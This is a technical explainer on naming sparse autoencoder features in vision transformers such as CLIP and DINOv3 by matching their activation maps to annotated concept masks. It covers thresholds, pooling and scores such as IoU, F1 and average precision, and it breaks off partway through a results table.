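# Labelling sparse autoencoder features in vision transformers with annotated concept data

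## What is being labelled, and where the labelling methods come from

A vision transformer is a neural network that converts an image into lists of numbers, called activations, which other programs can use to classify the image, find similar ones or mark out the objects in it. Most of the individual numbers have no clear meaning, so researchers train a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations in a more readable form, as a combination of learned features with only a small share active at a time. Some of these features respond to things people recognise at once. For example, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) found a crash feature that responds to wrecked cars, plane accidents, cartoon collisions and damaged metal in general.

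Training does not name the features. The crash feature is just number 20,652 of 24,576, and inspecting them all by eye takes far too long. Since 2024, researchers have therefore tried to automate the naming with methods that others developed from 2017 onwards for neurons in image classifiers. How well those methods work on features depends on what a feature is and how it differs from a neuron.

### From an image to activations

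The transformer comes from language processing, where its input is a sequence of tokens (roughly, words). *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images by cutting each image into a grid of square patches and treating each patch as a token. An image of $H \times W$ pixels with patches $P$ pixels wide gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. With the common sizes of 224 by 224 pixels for the image and 16 by 16 for each patch, that is a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches.

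The model flattens the pixel values of each patch into one long vector, multiplies it by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length $D$, and adds a position embedding that encodes where in the image the patch sat. It also places one extra vector at the front of the sequence. This is the class token, which belongs to no patch and serves to gather information about the image as a whole. The resulting 197 vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks:

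$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

MSA is self-attention, in which every token can draw information from every other token. MLP is a small network that processes each token separately, and LN is a normalisation step. The MSA and MLP blocks each add their output to the incoming vector. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream and often read activations from it.

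In the "Base" size of the model, $D$ is 768, so each layer outputs 197 vectors of 768 numbers for an image. A neuron is one of those 768 coordinates. Its values on the 196 patches, put back on the 14 by 14 grid, form an activation map of where in the image the neuron responds. The map is only approximate because self-attention has mixed information from the whole image into every patch token.

What the vectors represent depends on the training, which differs sharply between the two model families that recur throughout this work. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has an image encoder, which can be a vision transformer, and a text encoder. At each training step, it receives a batch of $N$ image-text pairs and computes the cosine similarity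 (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of every image with every text. Training raises the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. This produces a shared embedding space in which a picture of a tabby cat lies close to the phrase "a photo of a tabby cat".

That closeness holds at the end of the model. As Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) describe in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, the image side passes the class token through a final linear projection into the shared space. The patch tokens in the middle layers have not been directly trained against text, which makes it harder to name a mid-layer feature by finding the nearest word.

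DINO has no text encoder. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained it on photographs without captions or labels. Two networks with the same architecture, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of one image, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output for the class token. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. DINO's successor, DINOv2 (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023), uses more and better-curated data and adds a patch-level task, in which the student must match the teacher's vectors at the positions of patches hidden from the student.

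The patch task matters for labelling because comparisons with outlined objects rely on the patch tokens. In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) retrained the model with and without the patch task and tested whether patch vectors could match corresponding parts of objects across images. Adding the task raised the score from 32.0 to 42.5, but training on it without crop matching gave only 6.8. The newest version, which Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) describe in *DINOv3*, still learns from images only, and its developers aligned it with text after that training. Words therefore have no position in DINO's own activation space unless someone adds a mapping between the two.

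### Why single neurons are hard to name

Labelling neurons directly would be simpler than using an autoencoder, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. A neuron or feature that responds to only one concept is monosemantic. Joseph and colleagues show examples of both in CLIP. The images that most strongly activate a neuron have no clear common theme, while those for the chosen features share blond hair, a water background or printed words. Because Joseph and colleagues selected those features for particular tasks, the examples illustrate the contrast but don't measure how common it is.

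The leading explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that a network represents each property of the input as a direction in its activation space. If the properties have directions $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ and are present with strengths $s_1, s_2, \ldots$, the activation vector is the sum $s_1 w_1 + s_2 w_2 + \cdots$. A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $d$. A network can therefore represent many more properties than it has dimensions, but with some interference, since the presence of one property looks like a faint trace of others. The interference is small as long as few properties are present at once.

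Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a network small enough to inspect completely. They trained it to store five properties of differing importance in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neither dimension then stands for a single property, so every neuron is polysemantic.

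It is less certain whether large models work this way, and Elhage and colleagues are careful not to generalise from their toy model. The recent review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes superposition as a hypothesis, namely that the number of represented properties far exceeds the number of dimensions.

A neuron can also lack a clear meaning simply because the network has no incentive to align concepts with coordinates in that layer. An activation function that acts on each coordinate separately creates this incentive in some layers, but nothing does in the residual stream. One could rotate all of the residual stream's axes, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and the model would behave identically. Elhage and colleagues therefore reserve the word "neuron" for layers where the axes are special. The definition above counts every coordinate as a neuron, but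 a coordinate in the residual stream is little better than an arbitrary direction, so outperforming one is a low bar for a feature.

### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts lie along many almost-perpendicular directions, with few of them present at once, then one can try to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to do that. It takes an activation vector $x$ of length $d$, say one patch token from one layer, and computes

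$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder, on the left, produces a vector $z$ of length $m$, where $m$ is usually many times larger than $d$. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. The decoder, on the right, approximates the original vector from the remaining entries. Entry $j$ of $z$ is the activation of feature $j$, and column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction in the model's activation space. The full set of $m$ features is the dictionary. Stevens and colleagues used 24,576 features for a CLIP model with 768 neurons, or 32 features per neuron.

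Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

where the first term measures the error of the reconstruction, $S(z)$ grows as more features are active or as they are more strongly active, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The vision model itself stays frozen. The variants in use differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

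- The ReLU autoencoder sets negative values to zero and penalises the sum of the activations (the L1 norm), which has the side effect of shrinking all of them.
- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) adopted in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the $k$ largest activations for each input and needs no penalty.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ inputs, so that a complicated input can use more features than a plain one.
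- JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (2024), learns a threshold for each feature and sets anything below it to zero.
- Matryoshka autoencoders, from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), train nested dictionaries of increasing size together, which leaves general features in the small inner ones and specific features further out; *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies a similar design to CLIP.

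These choices affect the labels. Some features are dead, meaning that they never activate, so no method can label them. Gao and colleagues, working on language models, found that up to 90 per cent of a dictionary died when they took no countermeasures. The problem can be minor in vision. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, counted about 22 dead features out of 8,192 for a TopK autoencoder on CLIP. They also measured how similar the images that activate a given feature are to one another. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, average similarity fell from 0.498 to 0.424 for CLIP as $k$ rose from 32 to 128, and from 0.346 to 0.155 for a vision transformer trained on class labels. How monosemantic a dictionary looks therefore depends partly on $k$.

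Sparse autoencoders can also have many features active at once. In the ReLU autoencoders that Joseph and colleagues trained on CLIP, a patch token typically had 300 to 700 active features, compared with 20 to 50 for a token in the language model GPT-2. A patch covers only 32 by 32 pixels, so it probably doesn't contain several hundred separate things worth naming.

The training objective has no term for human concepts. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with $k = 1$ could reconstruct every activation perfectly by holding a separate entry for each one, but would be of no interest. Real dictionaries are far from that extreme, but in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) list several ways in which their features depart from the concepts people use. One concept can spread over several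 features (feature splitting), a general feature can miss cases that specialised features cover, and concepts that usually occur together can merge into one feature. They conclude that a match with human concepts needs testing each time, whatever the reconstruction error.

### Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect

The basic test comes from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which studied the convolutional networks that were then standard in computer vision. These networks also produce an activation map for each unit. *Network Dissection* proposed treating each unit as if it were a crude program for outlining some object, and checking which object it outlines best.

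For this they needed images in which people had already outlined many things. They merged five existing collections into one dataset, Broden (short for "broadly and densely labeled"), with 468 kinds of scene, 584 objects, 234 parts of objects, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. Coverage is uneven, with an average of 59,250 sample images per colour and 38 per scene.

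The procedure runs the entire dataset through the network and collects the activation map $A_k(x)$ of unit $k$ for every image $x$. It then finds the threshold $T_k$ that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in all images. Next it enlarges each activation map to the size of the annotations, by smooth interpolation, and marks every pixel at or above the threshold. This gives a mask $M_k(x)$ of the places where the unit responds most strongly. Finally it compares that mask with the human annotation $L_c(x)$ for each concept $c$, by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two masks share divided by the area that either covers:

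$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums run over the whole dataset, except for images that have no label of the same category as $c$. If the IoU exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept. A unit that exceeds this threshold for several concepts gets the highest-scoring one as its label. Bau and colleagues rated each layer by counting the different concepts its units detect.

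The threshold of 0.04 is so low partly because the mask covers only about 0.5 per cent of the dataset. If a concept covers 5 per cent of the area and every marked pixel falls inside it, the IoU is still only 0.1. A concept that covers more than an eighth of the area cannot pass unless the unit is more active on the images in the sum than elsewhere. The score depends on the size of the concept as well as on how well the unit tracks it.

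Bau and colleagues checked the labels with human raters, who saw the image regions that most activated a unit and judged whether a phrase described them. In the last convolutional layer of a network for recognising places, the raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 per cent of labels that people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. These percentages cover only units for which people had already agreed on an interpretation. Bau and colleagues attributed the poor result in the first layer to the dataset having too few words for the simple colours and textures that such units detect. They also found that randomly rotating a layer's axes removed most of its detectors, so in these networks, at least, individual units were meaningful things to label.

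The method's drawback is that someone must draw new outlines by hand for each new concept. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids this by running a set of unlabelled images through both the network under study and CLIP, which rates how well each image fits each word on a list. It then labels each neuron with the word whose ratings across the images best match the neuron's activations. The list was usually the 20,000 most common English words, but users can easily substitute another. The disadvantage is that the labels rely on CLIP's ratings instead of a person's judgement of what each image contains.

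### From neurons to features

A feature has an activation for every patch, just as a neuron does, so in principle both methods can treat a dictionary as one more layer of units. But a sparse autoencoder is worth training only if its features are easier to name than the neurons it started from. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes many features as substantially more monosemantic than neurons. The comparison is difficult, however, because a dictionary has many more members than the layer it describes, which gives every concept more chances of a good match. Joseph and colleagues changed the activations of single units and recorded which words CLIP's output moved towards. About 10 to 15 per cent of units had a precise effect, and the proportion was similar for features and neurons. Yet the features in their sample reached about 550 words of a 5,000-word vocabulary, while the neurons reached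 about 50. On these figures, the autoencoder's advantage comes from having more units, and it is not clear that a typical feature is more monosemantic than a typical neuron.

A fixed list of concepts can also miss what a feature represents. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that responds to Brazil, including views of Rio de Janeiro, the national flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The closest DINOv2 feature they found responded to the same pictures, but more strongly to lamps. A person can quickly recognise what the CLIP feature represents, but Broden's categories are scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, and none of them includes countries. Network Dissection would give the feature a label such as a colour of the flag, or a low score, which is also what a feature gets when it responds to unrelated things.

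## Choosing and preparing the activations to be matched

A Base-size vision transformer produces about 150,000 numbers per image in every layer. Before labelling anything, researchers must choose which of these numbers the sparse autoencoder learns from, then make its features and the human annotations comparable. These choices determine which labels a feature can receive.

### Class tokens or patches

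Researchers can train an autoencoder on class tokens or patch tokens. With class tokens, each feature has one activation per image and no activation map, so they can compare it only with image-level labels such as "contains a giraffe". The same is true of CLIP's final image embedding.

Klotz and colleagues trained dictionaries on the final-layer class tokens of CLIP and DINOv2. They matched the features to 312 attributes in CUB, a collection of bird photographs, and to 80 kinds of object in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. In one example, the features matched to "orange upperparts" responded most strongly to four images of orange birds, but in three of them the orange was on the underparts. The features seem to track orange plumage in general, and without a spatial map it is hard to tell which part of the bird they respond to.

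Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, built PatchSAE to recover this spatial information from CLIP. They took all 197 tokens from the residual stream at layer 11 of 12, and trained a ReLU autoencoder with 49,152 features on ImageNet. To see where a feature was active, they multiplied each image patch by the feature's activation there, which left the active patches visible and darkened the rest. In two pictures of hens in different styles, one feature was active on the bird both times, while features active in only one picture corresponded to yellow areas or a net. Lim and colleagues chose these examples because they were interpretable, so the examples don't show how typical such maps are. But such a map has the same form as an outline drawn by an annotator, so researchers can score how well the two match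 instead of judging by eye.

A patch-level dictionary also works with image-level labels, once each feature's patch activations are combined into one value per image. Using a dictionary trained on class tokens with patch-level labels is harder. One could run patch tokens through it, but they have different statistics from class tokens, and the features may not mean the same thing on both. Class tokens have practical advantages, though. Each image has only one to store, and in CLIP's last layer the class token is the one the model projects into the space it shares with text.

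### Layer and token type

The number of features available for labelling depends on the layer and the token. In CLIP, Joseph and colleagues found more active features on patches near the centre of the image than at the edges, and this pattern persisted to the final layer. The class token had few active features in the early layers and many more from about layer 6 or 7 of 12. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a software toolkit, provides separate autoencoders for class tokens, for patches and for both together. The share of features that ever activate rose with depth for class tokens and fell for patches. A class-token dictionary from an early layer can therefore have a low label yield simply because many of its features never activate.

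Later layers generally match named objects better. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on patch activations from DINOv3, discarding the class and register tokens, which belong to no patch. They tested the features on ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have outlined the objects. They scored them by average precision, which is high when the patches that most activate a feature are the ones showing the object. For the largest model, the mean over all classes rose from 0.076 at layer 14 to 0.319 at layer 24, the last. However, the selected autoencoders also differed in sparsity, with about 91 active features per patch at layer 14 and 6.5 at layer 24.

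An earlier layer sometimes works better than the last one. Beattie and colleagues got better results from layer 22 than from layer 24 when telling apart butterflies that mimic each other. *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*, which presents dictionaries for eight layers of a large CLIP model, reports a preliminary finding that layer 20 was the most monosemantic, although earlier work had more often used layer 22. The best layer may also depend on the concept. When Joseph and colleagues suppressed features to stop CLIP relying on misleading cues, layer 2 worked best for land and water backgrounds, and layers 7 and 8 worked best for blond hair. However, the gains were small, and the best layers were 5 and 9 under a looser rule for selecting features.

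### Maps that do not show a location

The activation maps of some patch-level features give little information about location. In large vision transformers, a few patch tokens, often in plain background areas, grow unusually large and carry information about the whole image. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) tested how stable the positions of these outlier tokens are in CLIP. They compared the overlapping area of two crops of the same image, shifted by one patch. The pixels there were identical, but the outlier tokens often appeared in different places.

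Ro and colleagues then applied the same test to each feature, using the five images that activated it most. Most maps stayed in place, but between 15 and 32 per cent of features, depending on the CLIP model, had maps that moved by more than a cutoff. They set the cutoff separately for each model by looking at the distribution.

A feature of this kind will have a low IoU with every outlined object, even if it responds consistently to some property of the whole image. In Ro and colleagues' examples, the images that activate an unstable feature often have less in common than those that activate a stable one, but some do share a theme. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) also warn in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* that looking at the most strongly activating images or patches may fail for features that are not localised. For these features, an image-level label is a fairer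 test than a mask.

### Fitting masks to the patch grid

Vision transformers usually take square images of a fixed size, so the annotations have to be resized and cropped in the same way as the images. For ADE20K, *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) scales the shorter side to 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224. A 4:3 photograph loses about 43 per cent of its area, and an image-level label may refer to an object that was cropped out. Beattie and colleagues avoided this problem by resizing each image to a grid of exactly 256 patches, with proportions close to the original.

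The masks are still much finer than the activation maps. One solution is to enlarge the map, either by smooth interpolation, as in Network Dissection, or by copying each patch's value to all the pixels it covers. The other is to shrink the mask. *ESSI* (Baker, 2026), which works with an image generator instead of a vision transformer, counts a patch as part of the object if more than half of its pixels belong to the object. This reduces the number of comparisons for a 224 by 224 image from 50,176 to 196, but thin objects disappear. A vertical lamp post 7 pixels wide covers at most 44 per cent of any 16-pixel patch, so no patch counts as lamp post. Enlarging the map keeps the post in the data, but a feature that is active on exactly the right column of patches still can't get an IoU above 0.44.

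If an image has a label but no outlines, one can copy the label to all of its patches. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026), a study of images of the digestive tract, does this for its classification data and notes that healthy tissue and background then count as abnormal. Copying labels can also severely lower a feature's score. If an object fills 20 of 196 patches and a feature fires on exactly those 20, its precision is perfect but its recall is only 10 per cent, which gives an F1 of 0.19. It makes more sense to keep the label at the image level and aggregate the feature's patch activations over the whole image.

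### From many patches to one value

Combining the patch activations of an image into one number is called pooling. If $z_{j,p}$ is the activation of feature $j$ on patch $p$, and the image has $N$ patches, the common choices are

$$\max_p z_{j,p}, \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_p z_{j,p}, \qquad \sum_p \mathbf{1}[z_{j,p} > \tau]$$

The count is the number of patches where the activation exceeds a small threshold $\tau$. Lim and colleagues used the mean to find the images that best represent a feature, and the count to decide which features are most active in an image. Beattie and colleagues used the maximum for the butterflies, whose distinguishing mark may be only a fringe on the hindwing.

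The choice between maximum and mean pooling can reverse how a feature ranks two images. If the feature reaches 10 on a single patch of the first image, 1 on 100 of the 196 patches of the second, and 0 elsewhere, maximum pooling ranks the first image higher (10 to 1), while mean pooling ranks the second higher (0.51 to 0.05). Maximum pooling therefore suits small objects, but a single outlier token can decide the result. Mean pooling is less sensitive to outliers and favours large objects and backgrounds.

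Pooling also makes features look less sparse. If a feature fired independently on each patch with a probability of 1 per cent, 86 per cent of images would contain at least one active patch. Real activations cluster on objects, so the true figure is lower, but a feature that is rare among patches can still be common among images.

### When a feature counts as active

Masks and most image-level labels are binary, whereas activations are continuous. Network Dissection's 0.5 per cent threshold suits neurons, whose values differ at almost every location, but a sparse autoencoder feature is zero on most patches.

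Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 patches, so that the top 0.5 per cent is 5,000 patches. If a feature fires on only 1,000 patches, the top 5,000 include 4,000 zeros, and the threshold falls to zero. Bau and colleagues mark every position *at or above* the threshold, which in this case would mark the entire dataset, because a feature's activation is never negative. The IoU with each concept would then equal the share of the area that the concept covers, and every rare feature would get the label of the most extensive concept. Marking only positions *above* the threshold avoids this and leaves the 1,000 active patches.

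A feature that fires on 50,000 patches has the opposite problem, because only its 5,000 strongest activations count. If a concept occupies exactly those 50,000 patches, the feature detects it perfectly, but its IoU is 5,000 / 50,000, or 0.1.

Both cases occur in practice. Dividing the number of active features per token by the size of the dictionary gives the share of tokens on which an average feature fires:

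| Dictionary | Active features per token | Dictionary size | Tokens per million on which an average feature fires | Contents of its top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, DINOv3 (Beattie and colleagues) | 379 | 16,384 | 23,100 | strongest 22% of its activations |
| ReLU, CLIP (Joseph and colleagues) | 300–700 | 49,152 | 6,100–14,200 | strongest 35–82% |
| Matryoshka with TopK, DINOv3 (Beattie and colleagues) | 64 | 16,384 | 3,900 | all of them, and 1,100 zeros |
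| TopK, CLIP (*A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*) | 32 | 65,536 | 490 | all of them, and 4,500 zeros |
| Matryoshka, DINOv3 (Beattie and colleagues) | 6.5 | 16,384 | 400 | all of them, and 4,600 zeros |

Individual features vary widely around these averages, so a single dictionary can contain both kinds. With a fixed 0.5 per cent threshold, a comparison between two dictionaries partly measures how sparse they are.

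The simplest alternative is to call a feature active wherever it is above zero, as Klotz and colleagues do. The feature's activations then determine the size of the mask, and the perfect detector above gets an IoU of 1. However, a faint response counts as much as a strong one, which matters most for ReLU dictionaries with hundreds of active features per patch. Lim and colleagues use a small positive threshold to remove the faintest responses. The rule also works badly when the map is enlarged smoothly. Interpolation spreads a non-zero value out to the centres of the neighbouring patches, so one isolated active patch produces a mask four times the patch's area. The rule is also unsuitable for neurons in the residual stream, which can be above zero on a large share of all patches.

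Klotz and colleagues deliberately discard activation strength. They want a feature to score badly if it stands for one concept when weakly active and another when strongly active, because such a feature is not monosemantic. They also tried matching on the raw activations, which was competitive on COCO with small and medium dictionaries but did much worse on the bird attributes. This is weaker evidence for the binary rule than it seems, because the scores used to compare the methods are themselves defined on binary activations.

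Beattie and colleagues keep the activation magnitudes. For each pair of a feature and a class, they fit a logistic curve, $\sigma(wz + b)$, that predicts from the activation $z$ whether a patch belongs to the class. This in effect gives each pair its own threshold. Average precision then needs no threshold, because it depends only on the order of the patches. The method works at any firing rate, but 16,384 features and 151 classes require about 2.5 million fitted curves.

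### Separate images for choosing and for scoring

Network Dissection sets the threshold, picks the label and reports the IoU on the same images. With a few hundred units, the risk of a chance match is modest, but it grows with the size of the dictionary. If a concept appears in 3 of 100 images, and 24,576 meaningless features each fire on 3 images at random, about 44 of those features will fire on at least two of the concept's three images. Each of the 44 would have an F1 of 0.67 or more, but that agreement would mostly disappear on new images.

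The remedy is to choose the label on one set of images and score it on another. Baker's method, for example, holds out 20 per cent of a concept's images. The split has to be by image because neighbouring patches often show the same surface and self-attention has already passed information between them, so a split by patch would put near-copies in both sets. Beattie and colleagues separated the data further by training their autoencoders on a different collection, ImageNet. They used the training part of ADE20K to choose among the autoencoders and the validation part to report the results. For rare concepts, however, holding out a fraction of the images leaves few for scoring the label. For an average scene in Broden, 20 per cent is about eight images.

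## Matching features to segmentation masks

Once activation maps and annotations share a grid, a feature can be matched to a concept by counting patches. This requires outlines of each concept rather than image-level labels. If every photograph of a boat also shows water, image-level labels cannot distinguish a boat feature from a water feature. For this reason, *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) evaluates features only on datasets in which every pixel has a class. One of them is ADE20K, whose standard benchmark has 150 classes, including both countable objects such as cars and extended regions such as sky and wall.

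### From masks to scores

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the vision model on the annotated images and collect the patch activations from the chosen layer.
2. Pass each patch through the sparse autoencoder's encoder to get one activation per feature.
3. Use the mask to give each patch a class, for example the class that covers most of its pixels.
4. Score every feature against every class, over all patches in the dataset.
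5. Keep the best pairs and score them again on images that played no part in the choice.

If features count as either active or inactive, a single matrix multiplication does most of the fourth step. Let $Z$ be a table with one row per patch and one column per feature, containing 1 where the feature is active and 0 elsewhere. Let $Y$ be the same kind of table for the classes. Then $O = Z^\top Y$ gives the overlap of every pair: $O_{jc}$ is the number of patches where feature $j$ is active and class $c$ is present. If the feature is active on $n_j$ patches in total and the class covers $m_c$, the usual scores are

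$$\text{precision} = \frac{O_{jc}}{n_j}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{O_{jc}}{m_c}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,O_{jc}}{n_j + m_c}, \qquad \mathrm{IoU} = \frac{O_{jc}}{n_j + m_c - O_{jc}}$$

Suppose a feature fires on 40 patches, the concept covers 50, and 30 patches are in both sets. Precision is the share of the feature's patches that show the concept, 30/40 or 0.75. Recall is the share of the concept's patches where the feature fires, 30/50 or 0.60. Together the feature and the concept cover 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 patches, so the IoU is 30/60, or 0.50. The F1 is (2 × 30)/(40 + 50), or 0.67.

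F1 and IoU measure the same overlap on different scales, since $F_1 = 2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1 + \mathrm{IoU})$. They always rank two candidates in the same order, but their thresholds are not interchangeable. The cutoff of 0.04 that Network Dissection applies to IoU corresponds to an F1 of about 0.08. Both scores ignore patches where the feature is inactive and the concept is absent, which matters because most concepts are rare. If the dataset in the example has 10,000 patches, a feature that never fires classifies 99.5 per cent of them correctly, but its F1 and IoU are zero.

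Average precision (AP) uses the strength of the activations as well. It ranks all patches from the most to the least strongly activated and works down the list, computing precision $P_n$ and recall $R_n$ at each point:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\, P_n$$

AP is 1 if every patch that shows the concept ranks above every other patch. If the ranking is random, AP is roughly the share of patches that show the concept.

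Purity looks only at the top of the list. It takes the $k$ patches that most activate the feature and gives the share that have the same class. In the example, purity and AP depend on where in the ranking the feature's ten mistakes fall:

| | The 30 correct patches rank first | The 10 mistakes rank first |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 |
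| AP (10,000 patches in all) | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Purity of the top 16 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

The last figure assumes that the ten mistakes belong to ten different classes. A person looking at the top images would call the first feature a clean detector and the second incoherent, even though both have the same IoU.

High purity can also be misleading, because a feature that fires on 16 patches of grass and misses all other grass has a purity of 1. Those 16 patches could even all come from one image. For the smallest DINOv3 model, Beattie and colleagues report almost the same purity in layers 7 and 12 (0.744 and 0.742), but a mean AP of 0.044 in layer 7 and 0.203 in layer 12.

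The last score, concept coverage, measures a whole dictionary by the share of classes for which at least one feature reaches a threshold. Beattie and colleagues use an AP of 0.3, which both features in the table would reach. The threshold is arbitrary, but it may matter little for comparisons. When Bau and colleagues varied their IoU threshold, the number of detectors changed in every network, but the ranking of the networks stayed the same.

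### What counts as a high score

A perfect score is not a realistic target for a single feature, since even a classifier trained on the masks falls well short. Stevens and colleagues trained a linear classifier on ADE20K, using all the neurons of each patch, and it reached a mean IoU of 0.351. They used it to study the effects of suppressing features, and did not score the features themselves against the masks.

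For each class, Mencattini and colleagues divide the highest F1 achieved by any single feature by the F1 of a linear classifier trained to detect the same class, which serves as the ceiling. A feature's F1 may be low because the model does not represent the class clearly or because the autoencoder failed to isolate it, and dividing by the ceiling helps separate these two reasons. With dictionaries of 3,072 features on DINOv2, the best TopK features reached 57.5 per cent of the linear classifier's F1 when 16 features were active per patch. The model therefore contains considerably more information about these classes than any one feature captures, partly because some features leave holes in the objects they detect.

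The percentage was also lower for less sparse dictionaries, falling from 58.0 to 48.0 for TopK and from 51.5 to 27.8 for ReLU as the number of active features rose from 8 to 256. Reconstruction improved over the same range, from 61 to 91 per cent of the variance for TopK. Choosing a dictionary by reconstruction error alone would therefore mean picking one of the worst for labelling.

### Two directions of search

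The table of scores has a row for each feature and a column for each concept, and one can search it by row or by column. Network Dissection finds the best concept for each unit, which shows what that unit responds to. Other methods start from the concept, which shows whether the dictionary contains a detector for it. Beattie and colleagues do this, as do Klotz and colleagues in the simplest of their methods, which finds the feature with the highest F1 for each concept.

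Finding the best concept for each feature and finding the best feature for each concept can give conflicting results. Suppose a feature fires on 100 patches, 60 showing buses and 40 showing trucks, in a dataset with 200 bus patches and 50 truck patches. Its F1 is 0.40 for "bus" and 0.53 for "truck", so the first search labels it "truck", although most of its activations are on buses. The second search may match it to "bus" if no other feature scores above 0.40 for that concept. Neither match shows that the feature fires on both buses and trucks.

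Choosing the closest concept for each feature always produces a label, even when nothing on the list describes the feature well. In one of Bau and colleagues' examples, the automatic label for a neuron was "crosswalk", while a person had described it as "horizontal lines". A cutoff removes the weakest matches, but it can't distinguish a crosswalk detector from a stripe detector that also matches crosswalks well.

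Searching for the best feature for each concept leaves most of a large dictionary unexamined. With 151 classes and 16,384 features, the search selects at most 151 features, or 0.9 per cent of the dictionary, and the rest could be meaningless without changing the result. Conversely, if every feature detected sky, all of them would receive a good label but only one class would have a detector. A dictionary can therefore have high concept coverage and low label yield, or the reverse. Showing that features in general are monosemantic requires evidence about typical features, which this search doesn't provide.

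### DINOv3 features on ADE20K

The most extensive test of this kind on a vision transformer is by Beattie and colleagues, published in November 2025 and revised in 2026. They wanted to find out whether sparse autoencoders could help scientists discover visual patterns that nobody has named yet. Since unnamed patterns have no annotations to check against, they tested whether the method recovers known concepts without being told about them.

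They trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on 100 million patch activations from ImageNet photographs. The main experiments used the 1,024-neuron last layer of a large DINOv3 model. For each class in ADE20K, they kept the feature whose logistic curve predicted the class with the lowest error. They then averaged the average precision (AP) of these features over the 151 classes to get the mean average precision (mAP).

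The results are for an autoencoder that was chosen using ADE20K's training masks. A scientist without annotations would have to choose one by other means.

They compared the features with three older ways of breaking activations into parts:

- *k*-means sorts the patches into clusters and represents each patch by the centre of its cluster.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most.
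- Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SemiNMF) writes each activation vector as a sum of learned components, as a sparse autoencoder does, with weights that can't be negative.

The plain sparse autoencoder, with a ReLU and no nesting, reached an mAP of 0.224, compared with 0.093 for PCA. Random rankings would average about 0.007, because the 151 classes together make up the whole dataset, so their average share is 1/151. PCA therefore finds some directions that correspond to the classes, and the autoencoder finds clearly better ones. The autoencoder also did better than the three alternatives on most of the other scores.

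More elaborate autoencoders did better still:

| Dictionary (16,384 features, DINOv3) | Active features per patch | mAP | Coverage at AP 0.3 | Classes covered, of 151 |
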